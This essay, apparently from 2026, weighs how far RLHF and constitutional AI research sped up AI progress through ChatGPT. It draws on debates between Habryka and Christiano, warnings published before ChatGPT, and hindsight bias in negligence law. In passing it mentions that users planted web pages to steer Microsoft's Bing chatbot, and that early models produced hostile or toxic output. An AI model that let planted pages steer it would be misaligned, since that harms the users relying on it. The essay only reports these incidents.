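Supervised fine-tuning also varies greatly in quality. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks with instructions, using about a million examples from each. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78 and 79 per cent of the time, and both did worse than the model trained on about 13,000 prompts with answers written by OpenAI's contractors. The public collections lean towards tasks that a computer can score, such as classification, while about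 57 per cent of OpenAI's customers' requests were for open-ended writing and brainstorming. A company without RLHF would have needed to pay people to write good examples, as OpenAI did.

Two of OpenAI's commercial models allow another comparison. Text-davinci-002 learned by imitation. OpenAI trained its successor, text-davinci-003, with RLHF and released it on 28 November 2022, two days before ChatGPT. Christiano said he had seen side-by-side comparisons suggesting "real but modest effects".

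Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* compares a GPT-3 model trained with RLHF to an older one. Scale had supplied OpenAI with human feedback, so it had a commercial reason to find that feedback helped. Both models sorted 250 Yelp reviews into positive, negative and neutral. With four examples in the prompt, the RLHF model got 87.2 per cent right and the older model 91.6 per cent. Without examples, the RLHF model was over 30 per cent more accurate than the older one, and about as accurate as the older one had been with examples. The RLHF model could also write rhyming verse, which the older model mostly failed to do, and its summaries were about 65 per cent longer.

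So a developer who already knew how to write prompts gained little on this task, while someone who typed a bare request, as most ChatGPT users did, gained a lot. Christiano may therefore have been right about the average effect but underestimated how much RLHF mattered to a product for the general public.

Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 does not isolate the effect of human ratings. According to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on human-written answers and on model outputs that raters had given the top score of 7 out of 7. Human ratings had therefore already improved the older model, and the tests measure only what reinforcement learning added. A critic who holds safety researchers responsible for all training on human ratings could count some of the older model's quality too. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*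 also pointed out that OpenAI might have improved text-davinci-003 in other ways at the same time.

Many people didn't know which models had been trained with RLHF. The forum post *OpenAI lied about SFT vs. RLHF* accuses the company of letting customers believe for ten months of 2022 that they were using models trained with RLHF. One commenter thought OpenAI hadn't explicitly lied but had done little to clear up the confusion. Either way, people who remember being impressed by "RLHF" in the summer of 2022 may be remembering a model trained by imitation.

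In a 2024 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked John Schulman, who led the team that built ChatGPT, whether outsiders could have made it with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman thought they could have made something "decently close" if the service had offered GPT-3.5. He said that training once on human-written answers would not have been enough, because a model struggles to imitate text that it would never have produced itself. People would have had to edit the model's own answers, retrain it on the edited versions, and repeat this several times. He said this could have got "pretty close" but would have been "non-trivial".

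Schulman's answer partly supports both sides. A good chatbot was possible without reinforcement learning, as Christiano maintained, but a substitute method would have taken skill and time, and Schulman said it would have needed to look "a bit more like RL".

### From better answers to a popular product

ChatGPT used a newer underlying model, GPT-3.5, so Habryka's claim that RLHF was about the only difference between it and GPT-3 is wrong. Christiano considered GPT-3.5 much more capable than GPT-3, and thought earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were far weaker. He attributed ChatGPT's success to OpenAI training it to talk directly to users, making it easy to access, and releasing it when few people realised how good language models had become.

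Schulman gave a similar explanation to Kara Manke of the University of California, Berkeley. He thought ChatGPT caught on because it was easier to use than models of similar quality, and perhaps because it made things up slightly less. Users also learned from one another what to do with it. Before the release, 30 or 40 friends and relatives of staff had tried and liked it, but "no one really raved about it". In Heaven's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), Jan Leike said the same basic models had been on OpenAI's developer service for almost a year without causing a sensation.

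"Easier to use" can mean a free web page with a text box or a model that works out what people mean. RLHF was partly responsible for the second. Leike said that OpenAI's raters had rewarded ChatGPT for being helpful and truthful, asking follow-up questions when a request was unclear, and not pretending to have abilities it lacked. People who credit ease of use are therefore giving RLHF some of the credit, whether or not they intend to.

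The chat format and the human feedback also improved each other. Schulman told Patel that OpenAI's earlier raters had struggled to say what counted as a helpful continuation of a text, but had an intuitive sense of how a helpful robot should talk. Dialogue gave them a clearer task, which made the model's personality more consistent.

WebGPT, the web-browsing forerunner of ChatGPT, already had the question-and-answer format and RLHF. A researcher who was on the team at about that time described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", since OpenAI had only to remove the unreliable browsing. Ngo understands that ChatGPT also inherited much of WebGPT's code. This history strengthens the case that people who cared about safety helped to build ChatGPT. It is weaker evidence about RLHF's particular contribution, because the format, the code and the training method all came from WebGPT together.

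Ideally, one would compare products that differ only in whether they had RLHF or only in whether they had a free chat interface. The actual releases don't provide that:

| | Developer service | Public chat interface |
|---|---|---|
| Without RLHF | text-davinci-002: months of use, no public craze | Possibly Microsoft's Bing chatbot |
| With RLHF | text-davinci-003: two days before ChatGPT appeared | ChatGPT: an immediate success |

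Two days is too short to show whether text-davinci-003 would have become famous by itself. The most important case for comparison is a public chatbot without RLHF, and Habryka thought Microsoft had released one in early 2023. Its Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, was often hostile and strange. Relying on guesses by the writer Gwern, Habryka said that Microsoft seemed to have trained it with the next best method after RLHF. He called the result "economically unviable" and concluded that RLHF had made chatbots commercially viable.

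Habryka made this conclusion conditional on Gwern being right, but Ngo, writing in 2026, states as fact that Bing's chatbot had no RLHF. Even if that is true, its behaviour could have other causes. One commenter argued that Microsoft had trained it badly, because it repeated itself in a way that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though they had no RLHF either. Habryka found this plausible, but offered to bet that more supervised training alone would still leave much worse failures than ChatGPT's. Bing's chatbot could also search the web, and users planted pages to steer it.

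Schulman's recollections further weaken the inference. OpenAI said Bing used a next-generation model that Microsoft had customised for search, and many people took this to be GPT-4. Schulman told Patel that the first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 sometimes gave "pretty unhinged outputs", even though they had gone through OpenAI's whole instruction-following process, which he called its flagship reinforcement learning effort. If an early GPT-4 could behave like that after such training, a chatbot's strange behaviour is poor evidence that it never had the training.

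RLHF doesn't reliably make a model inoffensive. When Ouyang and colleagues told InstructGPT to be toxic, it produced much more toxic text than GPT-3 did, because they had trained it above all to do what users asked. Their supervised model was the least toxic in those tests, but raters liked its answers least, perhaps because they were very short. RLHF makes a chatbot safer for a company's reputation only if the raters reward restraint, as ChatGPT's raters did when they favoured refusals.

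Another commenter suggested that RLHF improves a model's good answers only a little but does more to prevent bad ones, and that companies decide what to release mainly by how bad the worst answers are. This is the most persuasive version of Habryka's case. It would explain why RLHF makes only a modest difference in side-by-side tests but still matters to a large company with a reputation to protect. But OpenAI was a small company offering what it called a research preview, and it might well have released a somewhat worse chatbot.

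### From popularity to investment

Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as investing an extra $10 billion in AI capabilities research. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. Within about three months of the launch, OpenAI had signed a multibillion-dollar deal with Microsoft, and Heaven described a "gold rush" among companies and investors. But Christiano thought that OpenAI's value also owed much to GPT-4 and to its programming and image models, so the timing of the deal doesn't show how much of the money ChatGPT brought in.

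Christiano at first called the $10 billion figure unreasonable, because if every other cause got equally generous credit, the total would far exceed the effect being explained. But counterfactual effects can add up to more than the whole. If two founders could not have started their company without each other, the counterfactual effect of each is the entire company.

If a company worth 10 million dollars would not exist had either of its two founders not taken part, each founder's effect is 10 million dollars. Both figures are correct, but adding them counts the company twice.

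RLHF and the chat interface may be like the two founders. If ChatGPT would have flopped if either had been missing, then each was counterfactually responsible for all of its success, and a large share for the interface doesn't leave only a small one for RLHF. Habryka's "at least 50 per cent" can be used to estimate acceleration only if it means that ChatGPT would have had at most half the impact without RLHF. If it means that RLHF deserves half the credit, it leaves open what would have happened without RLHF.

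A commenter defended Habryka's figure in another way. Suppose that AI investment typically ends up 100 billion dollars above or below what people expected, and that a hundred independent causes of equal size produce this variation. Some push investment up while others push it down, so they partly cancel out. For independent causes, the squares of the typical effects add up, rather than the effects themselves:

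100 × (10 billion)² = (100 billion)²

Each cause can therefore move investment by 10 billion dollars without an accounting error. Habryka admitted that he had been thinking about the math slightly wrong too.

The two men came much closer to agreeing once Habryka explained what he was counting. He put total AI investment in 2023 at 200 to 500 billion dollars, including spending inside companies such as Google and Microsoft, which makes ten billion dollars 2 to 5 per cent of the total. Christiano replied that he was "probably happy to agree" with an increase of that size, and that ChatGPT had other accelerating effects.

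The investment total is doubtful. One commenter calculated that 50 billion dollars from a large technology company in one year would pay for about 55,000 people, assuming a salary of 300,000 dollars each and twice that in equipment. That seemed impossible to arrange so quickly, and the commenter guessed 50 billion for the major companies together. With a smaller total, the same 10 billion dollars would be a larger share. Habryka also raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50 per cent after seeing how fast its audience had grown, which would make the increase 15 billion dollars, or 3 to 7.5 per cent of his original total.

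### From investment to earlier capabilities

Christiano guessed that raising total investment by 2 to 5 per cent could bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Simple arithmetic gives figures of the same order, since an extra 2 to 5 per cent for one year pays for 1 to 2.6 more weeks of work at the old rate of spending. The real gain would be smaller, because each extra dollar achieves less than the one before and new staff take time to train. If the increase lasted several years, the weeks gained would add up. Overall, Christiano thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by 1 to 4 weeks.

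Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks of acceleration. He expected the new money to speed up AI three to five times as much per dollar as average AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards building general AI. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka went higher because he expected the first increase in spending to lead to others, and because he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made an enormous difference to the race. He said he didn't know what the multiplier should be. In the past he had "randomly guessed" that a dollar spent on AI applications speeds up AI a tenth as much as a dollar spent on research aimed directly at general AI, but he was hugely uncertain about that figure.

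These figures are all for ChatGPT as a whole, so an estimate for RLHF requires multiplying them by the share of ChatGPT's impact that depended on RLHF. Christiano thought the effect would have been "very similar" with supervised training on good dialogues. He gave no percentage, so the table uses 10 per cent to represent a view like his.

| Share that depended on RLHF | If ChatGPT sped up AI by 1 to 4 weeks | If ChatGPT sped up AI by 8 to 16 weeks |
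|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1 to 3 days | 6 to 11 days |
| 50 per cent | 4 to 14 days | 4 to 8 weeks |
| 100 per cent | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |

Under Habryka's assumptions, RLHF sped up AI through ChatGPT by four to eight weeks or more, compared with a few days at most under a view like Christiano's. Combining Habryka's estimate of RLHF's share of ChatGPT's effect with Christiano's estimate of the total effect gives between half a week and two weeks. The evidence on product quality suggests that a share of 10 per cent is too low, but Schulman's answer makes 100 per cent hard to defend. The total effect in weeks is harder to narrow down because it depends on guesses about how money turns into progress, which experiments on chatbots can't check.

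The release of GPT-4 gives a rough upper limit on how much ChatGPT sped up AI. Christiano thought people would have noticed how good language models had become when GPT-4 came out, if not before. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have set off the same rush of investment by itself, ChatGPT brought that rush forward by at most 15 weeks, and powerful AI by less, since powerful AI requires more than money. Habryka's upper figure of 16 weeks makes sense only if GPT-4 would have caused less excitement without ChatGPT before it. That is possible, because OpenAI might have offered GPT-4 only to developers.

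This limit applies to the decision to release ChatGPT, not to the invention of RLHF. OpenAI also used RLHF on GPT-4, so without the method both products would have been worse and the rush might have come even later. The table covers only the effect RLHF had through one product. It also leaves out the chance that someone else would soon have developed RLHF, which would lower every figure in it.

RLHF may also have advanced capabilities independently of investment. According to Patel, the version of GPT-4 current in May 2024 scored about 100 Elo points higher than the original, so people would prefer its answer about 64 per cent of the time. Schulman attributed most of this gain to post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after pretraining, including RLHF. He mentioned more and better data and repeated rounds of releasing a model and collecting feedback, so reinforcement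 learning accounted for only part of the gain.

Later models owe even more to post-training. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces its development from InstructGPT, which used supervised fine-tuning, then a reward model, then reinforcement learning, to 2025, when the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning "the centerpiece". If companies learned how to run reinforcement learning on language models from their experience with RLHF, reasoning models like R1 could have arrived sooner as a result, and neither Habryka nor Christiano included that in their estimates. But reasoning models learn largely from problems whose answers a computer can check, which requires no human ratings. The order in which the methods appeared doesn't show that the later ones depended on the earlier ones, so this possible effect remains unquantified.

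Popularity could also have slowed AI in some ways. One commenter expected that a sudden run of impressive products would alarm the public and increase support for regulation, and that Google and Microsoft might welcome rules that were expensive for smaller rivals. Christiano also called an earlier awakening to AI "plausibly positive". A law that delayed powerful AI by a month would cancel most of the accelerations in the table.

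### What constitutional AI could have changed

The estimates for ChatGPT don't cover constitutional AI, which Anthropic described in a paper published after ChatGPT's launch. A critic who claims that constitutional AI sped up AI has to point to a later effect, and cheaper feedback is the obvious candidate. An AI can compare far more pairs of answers than a team of contractors can, and can do it overnight.

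Replacing human ratings with AI ratings would not have saved much money in 2022. InstructGPT's reward model learned from about 33,000 prompts, and contractors ranked four to nine answers to each. Ranking four answers yields 6 pairwise comparisons and ranking nine yields 36, so a modest amount of human work produced many comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues reported that the data and all the training together cost only a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on GPT-3. Constitutional AI also still relied on people for the helpfulness ratings, which did most to make the assistant worth paying for.

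Cheap feedback would matter more as companies trained on more of it. Ngo describes constitutional AI as a first step, after which Anthropic used AI to write evaluations, search for faults in its models and help people answer questions. He expects that the next important obstacle to progress will be grading work that is hard to check. He also thinks that AI judges good enough to produce training data for current models will arrive before judges good enough to supervise much stronger ones. If he is right, research that builds on constitutional AI could speed up capabilities considerably. But this is a forecast about later methods, and he doesn't estimate how much time the 2022 paper saved.

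Other people were already close to the idea of AI feedback. Christiano recalls discussing with colleagues how an AI's predictions of what people would say could replace newly collected human ratings once models were good enough. Around the time of Anthropic's paper, other researchers were producing training examples by querying existing models. Anthropic may therefore have brought AI feedback forward by months rather than years, though nobody has measured this.

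To show that constitutional AI sped up AI, a critic would need to compare models trained with human and AI ratings at equal cost, and then show that the savings led to earlier releases or more capable models. The InstructGPT paper provides the first part of this kind of evidence for RLHF. For constitutional AI, critics have so far offered a plausible mechanism but no estimate of how much money or time it saved.

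## What the record written before ChatGPT shows

In early 2023, Oliver Habryka and Paul Christiano disagreed in the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* about what Christiano had said before ChatGPT came out. Habryka recalled Christiano saying that RLHF was quite unlikely to have as big an effect as it did. Christiano replied that his position had always been that somebody would do RLHF sooner or later.

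Habryka was remembering an answer about how much RLHF would matter, while Christiano was remembering one about whether RLHF needed him to work on it. Christiano could easily have given both answers, since other people can put off working on a method that matters little for now.

Habryka admitted that he might have the details wrong. Some of the arguments had taken place online, so he suggested going back through their old comments, but they went on to discuss investment figures instead. A 2021 comment in which Habryka predicted that human feedback would make chatbots profitable, or in which Christiano predicted that it wouldn't, would be better evidence than anything either of them remembered in 2023, because by then both knew the outcome. The students who misremembered their forecasts of Nixon's trips also knew how the trips had turned out.

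Habryka attributed to Christiano the argument that if a lack of RLHF were holding back commercial AI, people who cared mainly about capabilities would already be working on it. Whether or not Christiano used this argument, it holds only if such people can recognise a good opportunity. Demis Hassabis had expected the method to fail, and by Christiano's account most machine learning researchers before 2017 wrongly thought it impractical. Someone who believed these researchers were wrong had little reason to treat their lack of interest as a sign that RLHF had no commercial value.

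### What there was to see in 2017, 2020 and 2022

The researchers chose to start work on RLHF in 2017, to apply it to language models in 2018 and 2019, to put it into a product by January 2022 and to release ChatGPT that November. They had more information at each decision. Critics often ask whether the researchers should have known, as if they had made only one decision.

The first evidence about language came in mid-2017, when Alec Radford helped Christiano build a prototype that applied human feedback to LSTMs, the kind of network that transformers later replaced in language models. According to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, the prototype didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI around the same time and was more convinced than Christiano that language models were the most important thing to study. He started a larger team in 2018, which had to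 build a lot of infrastructure before it finished its first project in 2019.

Christiano wrote this account after ChatGPT, so his memory may have distorted it. But if it is accurate, a careful observer in the summer of 2017 would have seen human feedback work on simulated robots and give disappointing results on text. Predicting a race between Google and Microsoft from those results would have taken unusual foresight. By September 2020, published results on summarisation showed that people preferred the summaries of a small model trained with human feedback to those of a much larger model trained without it. By early 2022, OpenAI's customers were using a model trained with human feedback. The criticism that researchers should have expected commercial effects is therefore much stronger for 2022 than for 2017.

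### A warning in June 2022

Hendrycks and Mazeika gave the clearest of the warnings considered here in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). They wanted safety researchers to stop assuming that anything called safety research makes the world safer. A researcher who improves a model's score on a safety measure may have made the model safer without changing its general abilities, or may have made it more capable in general, which raised its safety score along with its other scores. Hendrycks and Mazeika called the unintended gain in general ability a "capabilities externality".

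One of their examples was modelling user preferences, which they said "can have predictable capabilities externalities". They pointed to recent language models that used reinforcement learning to learn what users liked in summaries, answers to questions and computer code. Researchers often described this as teaching human values. Hendrycks and Mazeika thought it could amount to making the models more intelligent, because "users prefer smarter models". They suggested modelling more lasting values instead, such as knowledge and friendship.

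Their second example fits WebGPT, though they didn't mention that model by name. Making a model more truthful can mean making it more honest, better at knowing how sure to be, or right more often. The last is an ordinary gain in capability. WebGPT's web browsing was supposed to make it more honest, but looking things up mostly helps a model to be right.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also answered some of the arguments that safety researchers at AI companies were making. One was that people need more capable models to study long-term safety problems. They replied that researchers already had plenty of neglected problems to study, and that safety researchers could let others advance capabilities and then use the results themselves. Another was that a team with the purest motives should race ahead of its competitors. They thought it "highly dubious" that anyone could reliably keep a large lead, and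 doubted that racing was a better use of resources than safety research even for a team that could.

This was a good warning, and hindsight about ChatGPT can't have influenced it, because it came five months before ChatGPT. But it also came about five months after OpenAI had made InstructGPT the default for its customers, and long after Dario Amodei had argued for building larger models in order to study them. It is therefore evidence of what was foreseeable to people deciding whether to release a chatbot in late 2022, but not to people deciding whether to begin in 2017.

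In their warning, Hendrycks and Mazeika worried that preference training would make models smarter, whereas critics now usually argue that RLHF mainly made existing ability easier to use, which attracted customers, money and rivals. Hendrycks and Mazeika listed competitive pressure and an AI arms race among the dangers of AI, but they didn't connect either to human feedback.

They recommended that researchers measure a method's effect on general ability as well as on safety, and showed how this might work for anomaly detection, which means spotting inputs unlike anything a model has seen. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at anomaly detection anyway, but some methods improve detection without improving accuracy. Their warning therefore applied to some projects and not others, which at least gave researchers a reason to choose between them.

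### A warning from people doing the work

Daniels-Koch and Freedman, of the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, published a warning about their own research in *The Expertise Problem* (2022), less than three weeks before ChatGPT's release. They studied what RLHF should do when some raters know more than others. They simulated four raters, each reliable on a different part of a task. A simulated walking figure scored 890 on average when the system always consulted the rater who knew most about the question, and 259 when it picked raters at random.

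In an appendix to their paper, Daniels-Koch and Freedman answered a question about how their research could hasten general capabilities or existential risk. They wrote that learning from human ratings had already produced a "remarkable improvement" in language models, and that further progress might bring dangerous AI closer. It might also reduce the expertise needed to train a model, so that more people could build one for harmful purposes.

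They also noted that colleagues often described such gains as "reducing the alignment tax". The alignment tax is the money or performance a company gives up to make its AI behave well. People usually speak of lowering it as a good thing, but a company has no reason to resist a safety method that also improves its product. In the same appendix, they answered "Not to our knowledge" when asked whether their approach would require sacrificing general ability or economic usefulness. That is a reason to expect companies to adopt the method and to expect it to help them sell things.

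They still expected better reward modelling to reduce existential risk overall. They thought AI would get good at anything easy to measure, such as attracting clicks, whether or not safety researchers helped. They thought human feedback might let progress on work that is hard to measure, including alignment research, keep up with progress on easily measured work. They called the outcome uncertain and referred readers to Hendrycks and Mazeika for the opposing argument.

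So at least two people in the field saw the risk, wrote it down and went ahead. This makes it harder to claim that nobody could have known, but it supports the other defence, that researchers knowingly accepted some acceleration in return for safety. Critics can correctly object that the two gave no figures for either the acceleration or the safety benefit, but a small paper about simulated raters hardly needed them, and it presumably did almost nothing to speed up AI.

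The two warnings from 2022 are not independent, so they are not evidence that four people each saw the danger on their own. Daniels-Koch and Freedman cited the earlier paper, also by two researchers, for the claim that RLHF could advance capabilities. They took that worry seriously enough to answer questions about it in an appendix, which follows the kind of questionnaire the earlier pair had designed for this purpose.

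### What Yudkowsky liked about the 2020 paper

Eliezer Yudkowsky was among the people most alarmed about AI, so his reaction to early work on RLHF helps show whether it looked dangerous at the time. In a 2026 comment on *What just happened?*, someone told Richard Ngo that Yudkowsky had "very much liked the RLHF paper".

A correction followed. Yudkowsky had praised the 2020 follow-up paper on summarising text, by Stiennon and colleagues, not the original RLHF paper. He liked that the team had expected the method to break down if a model was optimised too hard for a high reward score, and had measured when this happened. According to the correction, Yudkowsky confirmed in 2026 that this was what he had liked, and said that such foresight had been "unprecedented back then". The first commenter accepted the extra context but thought another of Yudkowsky's posts in the same thread might show broader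 approval of the research.

Ngo called the praise "a surprising and useful datapoint". He said it might move him a bit from the view that "this went badly in a predictable way" towards thinking that the work was a reasonable bet that "just looks bad in hindsight". He didn't mention the correction in his reply. It should have made this shift smaller, because careful testing of a method has little to do with its commercial effects.

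Yudkowsky's silence about commercial effects is weak evidence that the danger of a race wasn't obvious in 2020. He is one of the people most likely to have mentioned an obvious danger, but he was praising one feature of a paper in a short public post and had no particular reason to list objections to the rest.

The episode also shows why old documents are useful. A statement from 2020 changed Ngo's mind at least a little, after pages of argument about what would have happened without RLHF had failed to.

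### Scoring the statements

A forecast of acceleration can be right about its direction, size and date. Direction is the easiest to get right, because a prediction that a method will speed up AI is correct whether the method brings powerful AI closer by a day or by ten years. Habryka and Christiano agree that releasing ChatGPT brought powerful AI closer, but disagree about whether it did so by a few weeks or a few months. A warning that gives only a direction can't help settle their disagreement.

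For comparison, Ngo remembers Jan Leike telling DeepMind's safety team in 2019 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities, was about six years away. Hardly anyone at DeepMind except its co-founder Shane Legg sympathised with this view. Ngo credits Leike with seeing that AI would advance faster than almost anyone thought, but calls the view "literally wrong" because Leike and Amodei had both expected AGI to exist by now.

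| Statement | Direction | Size | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habryka's warnings, as he recalled them in 2023 | Right: RLHF would remove an obstacle to sales | None recorded | None recorded |
| Leike's talk in 2019, as Ngo recalled it in 2026 | Right: AI would advance faster than most expected | AGI | Too early: about 2025 |
| Yudkowsky's praise of the 2020 paper | None | None | None |
| Hendrycks and Mazeika, June 2022 | Right: preference training can advance capabilities | None | None |
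| Daniels-Koch and Freedman, November 2022 | Right: better reward models might hasten AI | None | None |

The only statement that gave a date got the date wrong, and the most accurate statements were those that claimed the least. These statements were still useful, just as a doctor's warning that a drug can damage the liver is useful even if it doesn't say how badly or when. But a patient would want to know how often the damage happens before refusing the drug, and nobody in 2022 gave that kind of information about RLHF.

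By the time of the two 2022 papers, the direction of the effect hardly needed forecasting. Daniels-Koch and Freedman could write that reward modelling "has improved capabilities" because InstructGPT was already public. How the public and the large technology companies would react was still unknown, and neither paper predicted it. Even the people who launched ChatGPT were surprised by its popularity.

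### The warnings that nobody remembers

People quote a warning for years if it comes true, but they usually stop mentioning it if it doesn't. Anyone who looks back from a known disaster will therefore find several people who predicted it, even if those people were no better than anyone else at telling dangerous projects from harmless ones.

In about 2018, Legg ran a secretive group at DeepMind called the AGI team, which trained AIs to control characters in simulated worlds. For a while it was building a huge game world called Gaia, where agents were supposed to become intelligent by hunting and eating one another, much as animals had. Some of Ngo's friends at the company nicknamed the group the "danger team". Ngo doesn't think anything ever came of Gaia. If Gaia had produced the first powerful AI, historians would now be asking how DeepMind could have ignored a group that its own staff called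 dangerous. The nickname was perhaps half a joke, as are many remarks that later look prophetic.

A larger predicted acceleration has also not happened so far. Yudkowsky originally expected AI to go from modest ability to superintelligence very abruptly, while Christiano argued in 2018 for a slower rise. Ngo thinks events have vindicated Christiano on this point.

How much a warning should worry a researcher depends on how often people give such warnings about harmless work. The invented researcher of 2018 should stop if the chance of a race is above about 2.4 per cent. Suppose that one safety project in a hundred sets off a race, and that colleagues warn about 80 per cent of the ones that do. If the same colleagues also warn about 40 per cent of harmless projects, a warning about hers raises the chance from 1 per cent to about 2:

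(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.4) ≈ 0.02

She can go ahead. But if her colleagues are harder to alarm, and warn about only 5 per cent of harmless projects, then the same words from the same people mean something quite different:

(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.14

Now she should stop. The figures are made up, but the whole gap between 2 and 14 per cent comes from the false alarms, which people forget. Habryka may well have warned about RLHF for two years. To judge how much Christiano should have listened, one would also need to know what else Habryka was warning about.

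Ngo has since given a warning that will be a fair test of this. In a footnote to *What just happened?*, he says he is "somewhat worried" that Christiano's current research, on explaining how neural networks reach their answers, could drift from its theory towards better performance, as RLHF did, though he hasn't looked into it enough to be confident. People will quote the footnote if that happens, but otherwise they will probably forget it.

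People can forget good judgment too. A researcher in a Prague group that studies AI alignment told Ngo that in early 2023 the group had listed several easy ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them somewhere to write out intermediate reasoning. The group published nothing about them and worked on something else. "You get ~zero credit for steps not taken," the researcher wrote, adding that the group had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Ngo partly agreed. He said the writer Ben Hoffman had been making points like Ngo's years before, but the wider community had hardly noticed him.

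One commenter proposed that people who hold back an idea should publish a hash of it, a short string of characters computed from the text. The hash doesn't reveal the text, but anyone who later sees the text can check that it matches, so the writer could prove in 2026 what they had thought in 2021. Another commenter had considered doing this but decided it was too much trouble, because showing that an idea was any good would take a lot of writing and perhaps some experiments.

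The same method would suit warnings better than inventions, since a warning needs only a few sentences and a number. It would also prevent some of the forgetting, because if someone published a hundred sealed warnings and opened only the three that came true, people could still count the other ninety-seven hashes.

### Why insiders wrote down so little

The shortage of warnings from inside AI companies doesn't show that people there had no worries, because their employers gave them other reasons to keep quiet. A commenter who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018 said that public statements were supposed to attract favourable attention or none. Researchers who were asked about existential risk were told to call such talk alarmism from science fiction, then steer the conversation towards health or the climate. The commenter said it took months of argument inside the company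 to change this, and thought the resistance came not from the top but from middle managers who didn't understand that AGI was plausible in the near term.

OpenAI was more open in some ways. In August 2022 one of its employees published *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* on a public forum, setting out which beliefs about the company were accurate, which were mistaken and which were the writer's own opinions. The post disclosed that chief executive Sam Altman and chief technology officer Mira Murati had reviewed a draft, so readers could take this into account. Having executives review a draft is a good way to catch mistakes, but not a good way to find out what employees were afraid of.

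Ngo says there were very few public discussions before ChatGPT of whether the alignment community should challenge AI companies. He also mentions a long document that Amodei wrote in about 2018 but never released, arguing that AI would advance mainly through more computing power. A document like that could show what one of the central people expected, and when. Companies or their former staff could settle some questions that memory can't by publishing such documents with their original dates.

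### How well experts predict research

All this assumes that a careful expert could have predicted what RLHF would do, but experts may not be good at predicting research results in general. Wen and colleagues tested this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025). They took pairs of ideas from conference papers and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. On ideas about language processing, human experts chose correctly 48.9 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance, while an AI system trained for the task was correct 64.4 per cent of the time.

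The test was hard in one respect. Somebody had thought both ideas in each pair worth trying, so probably few were hopeless, and the difference between two decent methods may be small. The improvement from GPT-3 to InstructGPT was large, and large effects should be easier to foresee. The experts' task was easier in another respect, because they only had to say which method would do better on a known test. A researcher in 2017 who wanted to foresee the race had to predict that the method would work on language, that a company would sell it, that it would be popular and that competitors would rush to respond.

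Being right about one question is also weak evidence of being right about another. Ngo thinks Christiano was right about the gradual rise of AI and how far ordinary deep learning would go, but complains that people then took this record as evidence for OpenAI's research and strategy, which were separate matters. Christiano was badly wrong about how large models would need to be for debate, which was part of the follow-up work that was supposed to justify RLHF.

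The difficulty of forecasting only partly excuses researchers if their work sped up AI. People can't be blamed for failing to see what nobody could see, but a researcher who knows that experts do little better than chance has no good reason to be sure whether a project will set off a race. Christiano's reported view that a large effect was "quite unlikely" was itself a forecast, and so was every estimate of how much good the research would do. If such forecasts are worth little, the sensible response in 2019 or 2022 was to put the chance of a race somewhere above zero and consider how much harm being wrong would do.

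## How courts handle foreseeability once harm is known

American lawyers often describe negligence in the same way, by weighing the chance of a harm against its size. A negligence case reaches court only after someone has been harmed, so judges and jurors face the same difficulty as anyone who judges the RLHF researchers today. Lawyers have long known about this problem and have several ways of dealing with it.

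### The negligence test

To win a negligence case, the injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, broke it and caused damage as a result. The duty covers harm that a reasonable person would have foreseen with the information available beforehand. Honest ignorance of a risk is no excuse if a careful person would have known about it. The harm need not have been likely, so a driver who speeds past a school can't use the fact that most speeding drivers hit nobody as a defense.

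How much care is reasonable depends partly on what it costs. In a 1947 case about a barge, Judge Learned Hand put this as a formula. A precaution is due if:

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the injury without it, and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose a farmer keeps a bull beside a road. A stronger fence would cost £5,000 for the year, and an escaped bull would do £100,000 of damage. On everything the farmer knows, the chance of an escape is 2 per cent:

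0.02 × £100,000 = £2,000

The fence costs more than the loss it would be expected to prevent, so the farmer can reasonably do without it. Then the bull gets out. The jurors try to work out how likely this looked beforehand and settle on 10 per cent:

0.10 × £100,000 = £10,000

Now the farmer is negligent, although the only thing that has changed is the jurors' estimate.

A rise from 2 to 10 per cent is larger than hindsight usually produces. Fischhoff's students doubled the odds on average, which would raise 2 per cent only to about 4, below the 5 per cent at which the fence is worth buying. But if the real chance were 3 per cent, the same doubling would bring the estimate to about 6, and the farmer would lose.

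For RLHF, B would be the burden of holding the method back, including any safety gains lost or delayed, and L would be the harm done by a race. Neither has an agreed value. People can't normally sue over the speeding up of an industry, so only the courts' reasoning applies here, not the law itself.

### Experiments with jurors, judges and doctors

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested Hand's formula on 76 Stanford students, who listened to a tape about a new drawbridge in Duluth. Some acted as a planning committee and decided whether the city should pay someone to operate the bridge in winter, when ice or debris caught under it might cause a flood. Others acted as jurors and heard that the city had not hired an operator, that a barge and ice had blocked the river, and that the flood had damaged a bakery. An operator cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1 million,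 so under the formula both groups should have judged an operator worth hiring if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10 per cent.

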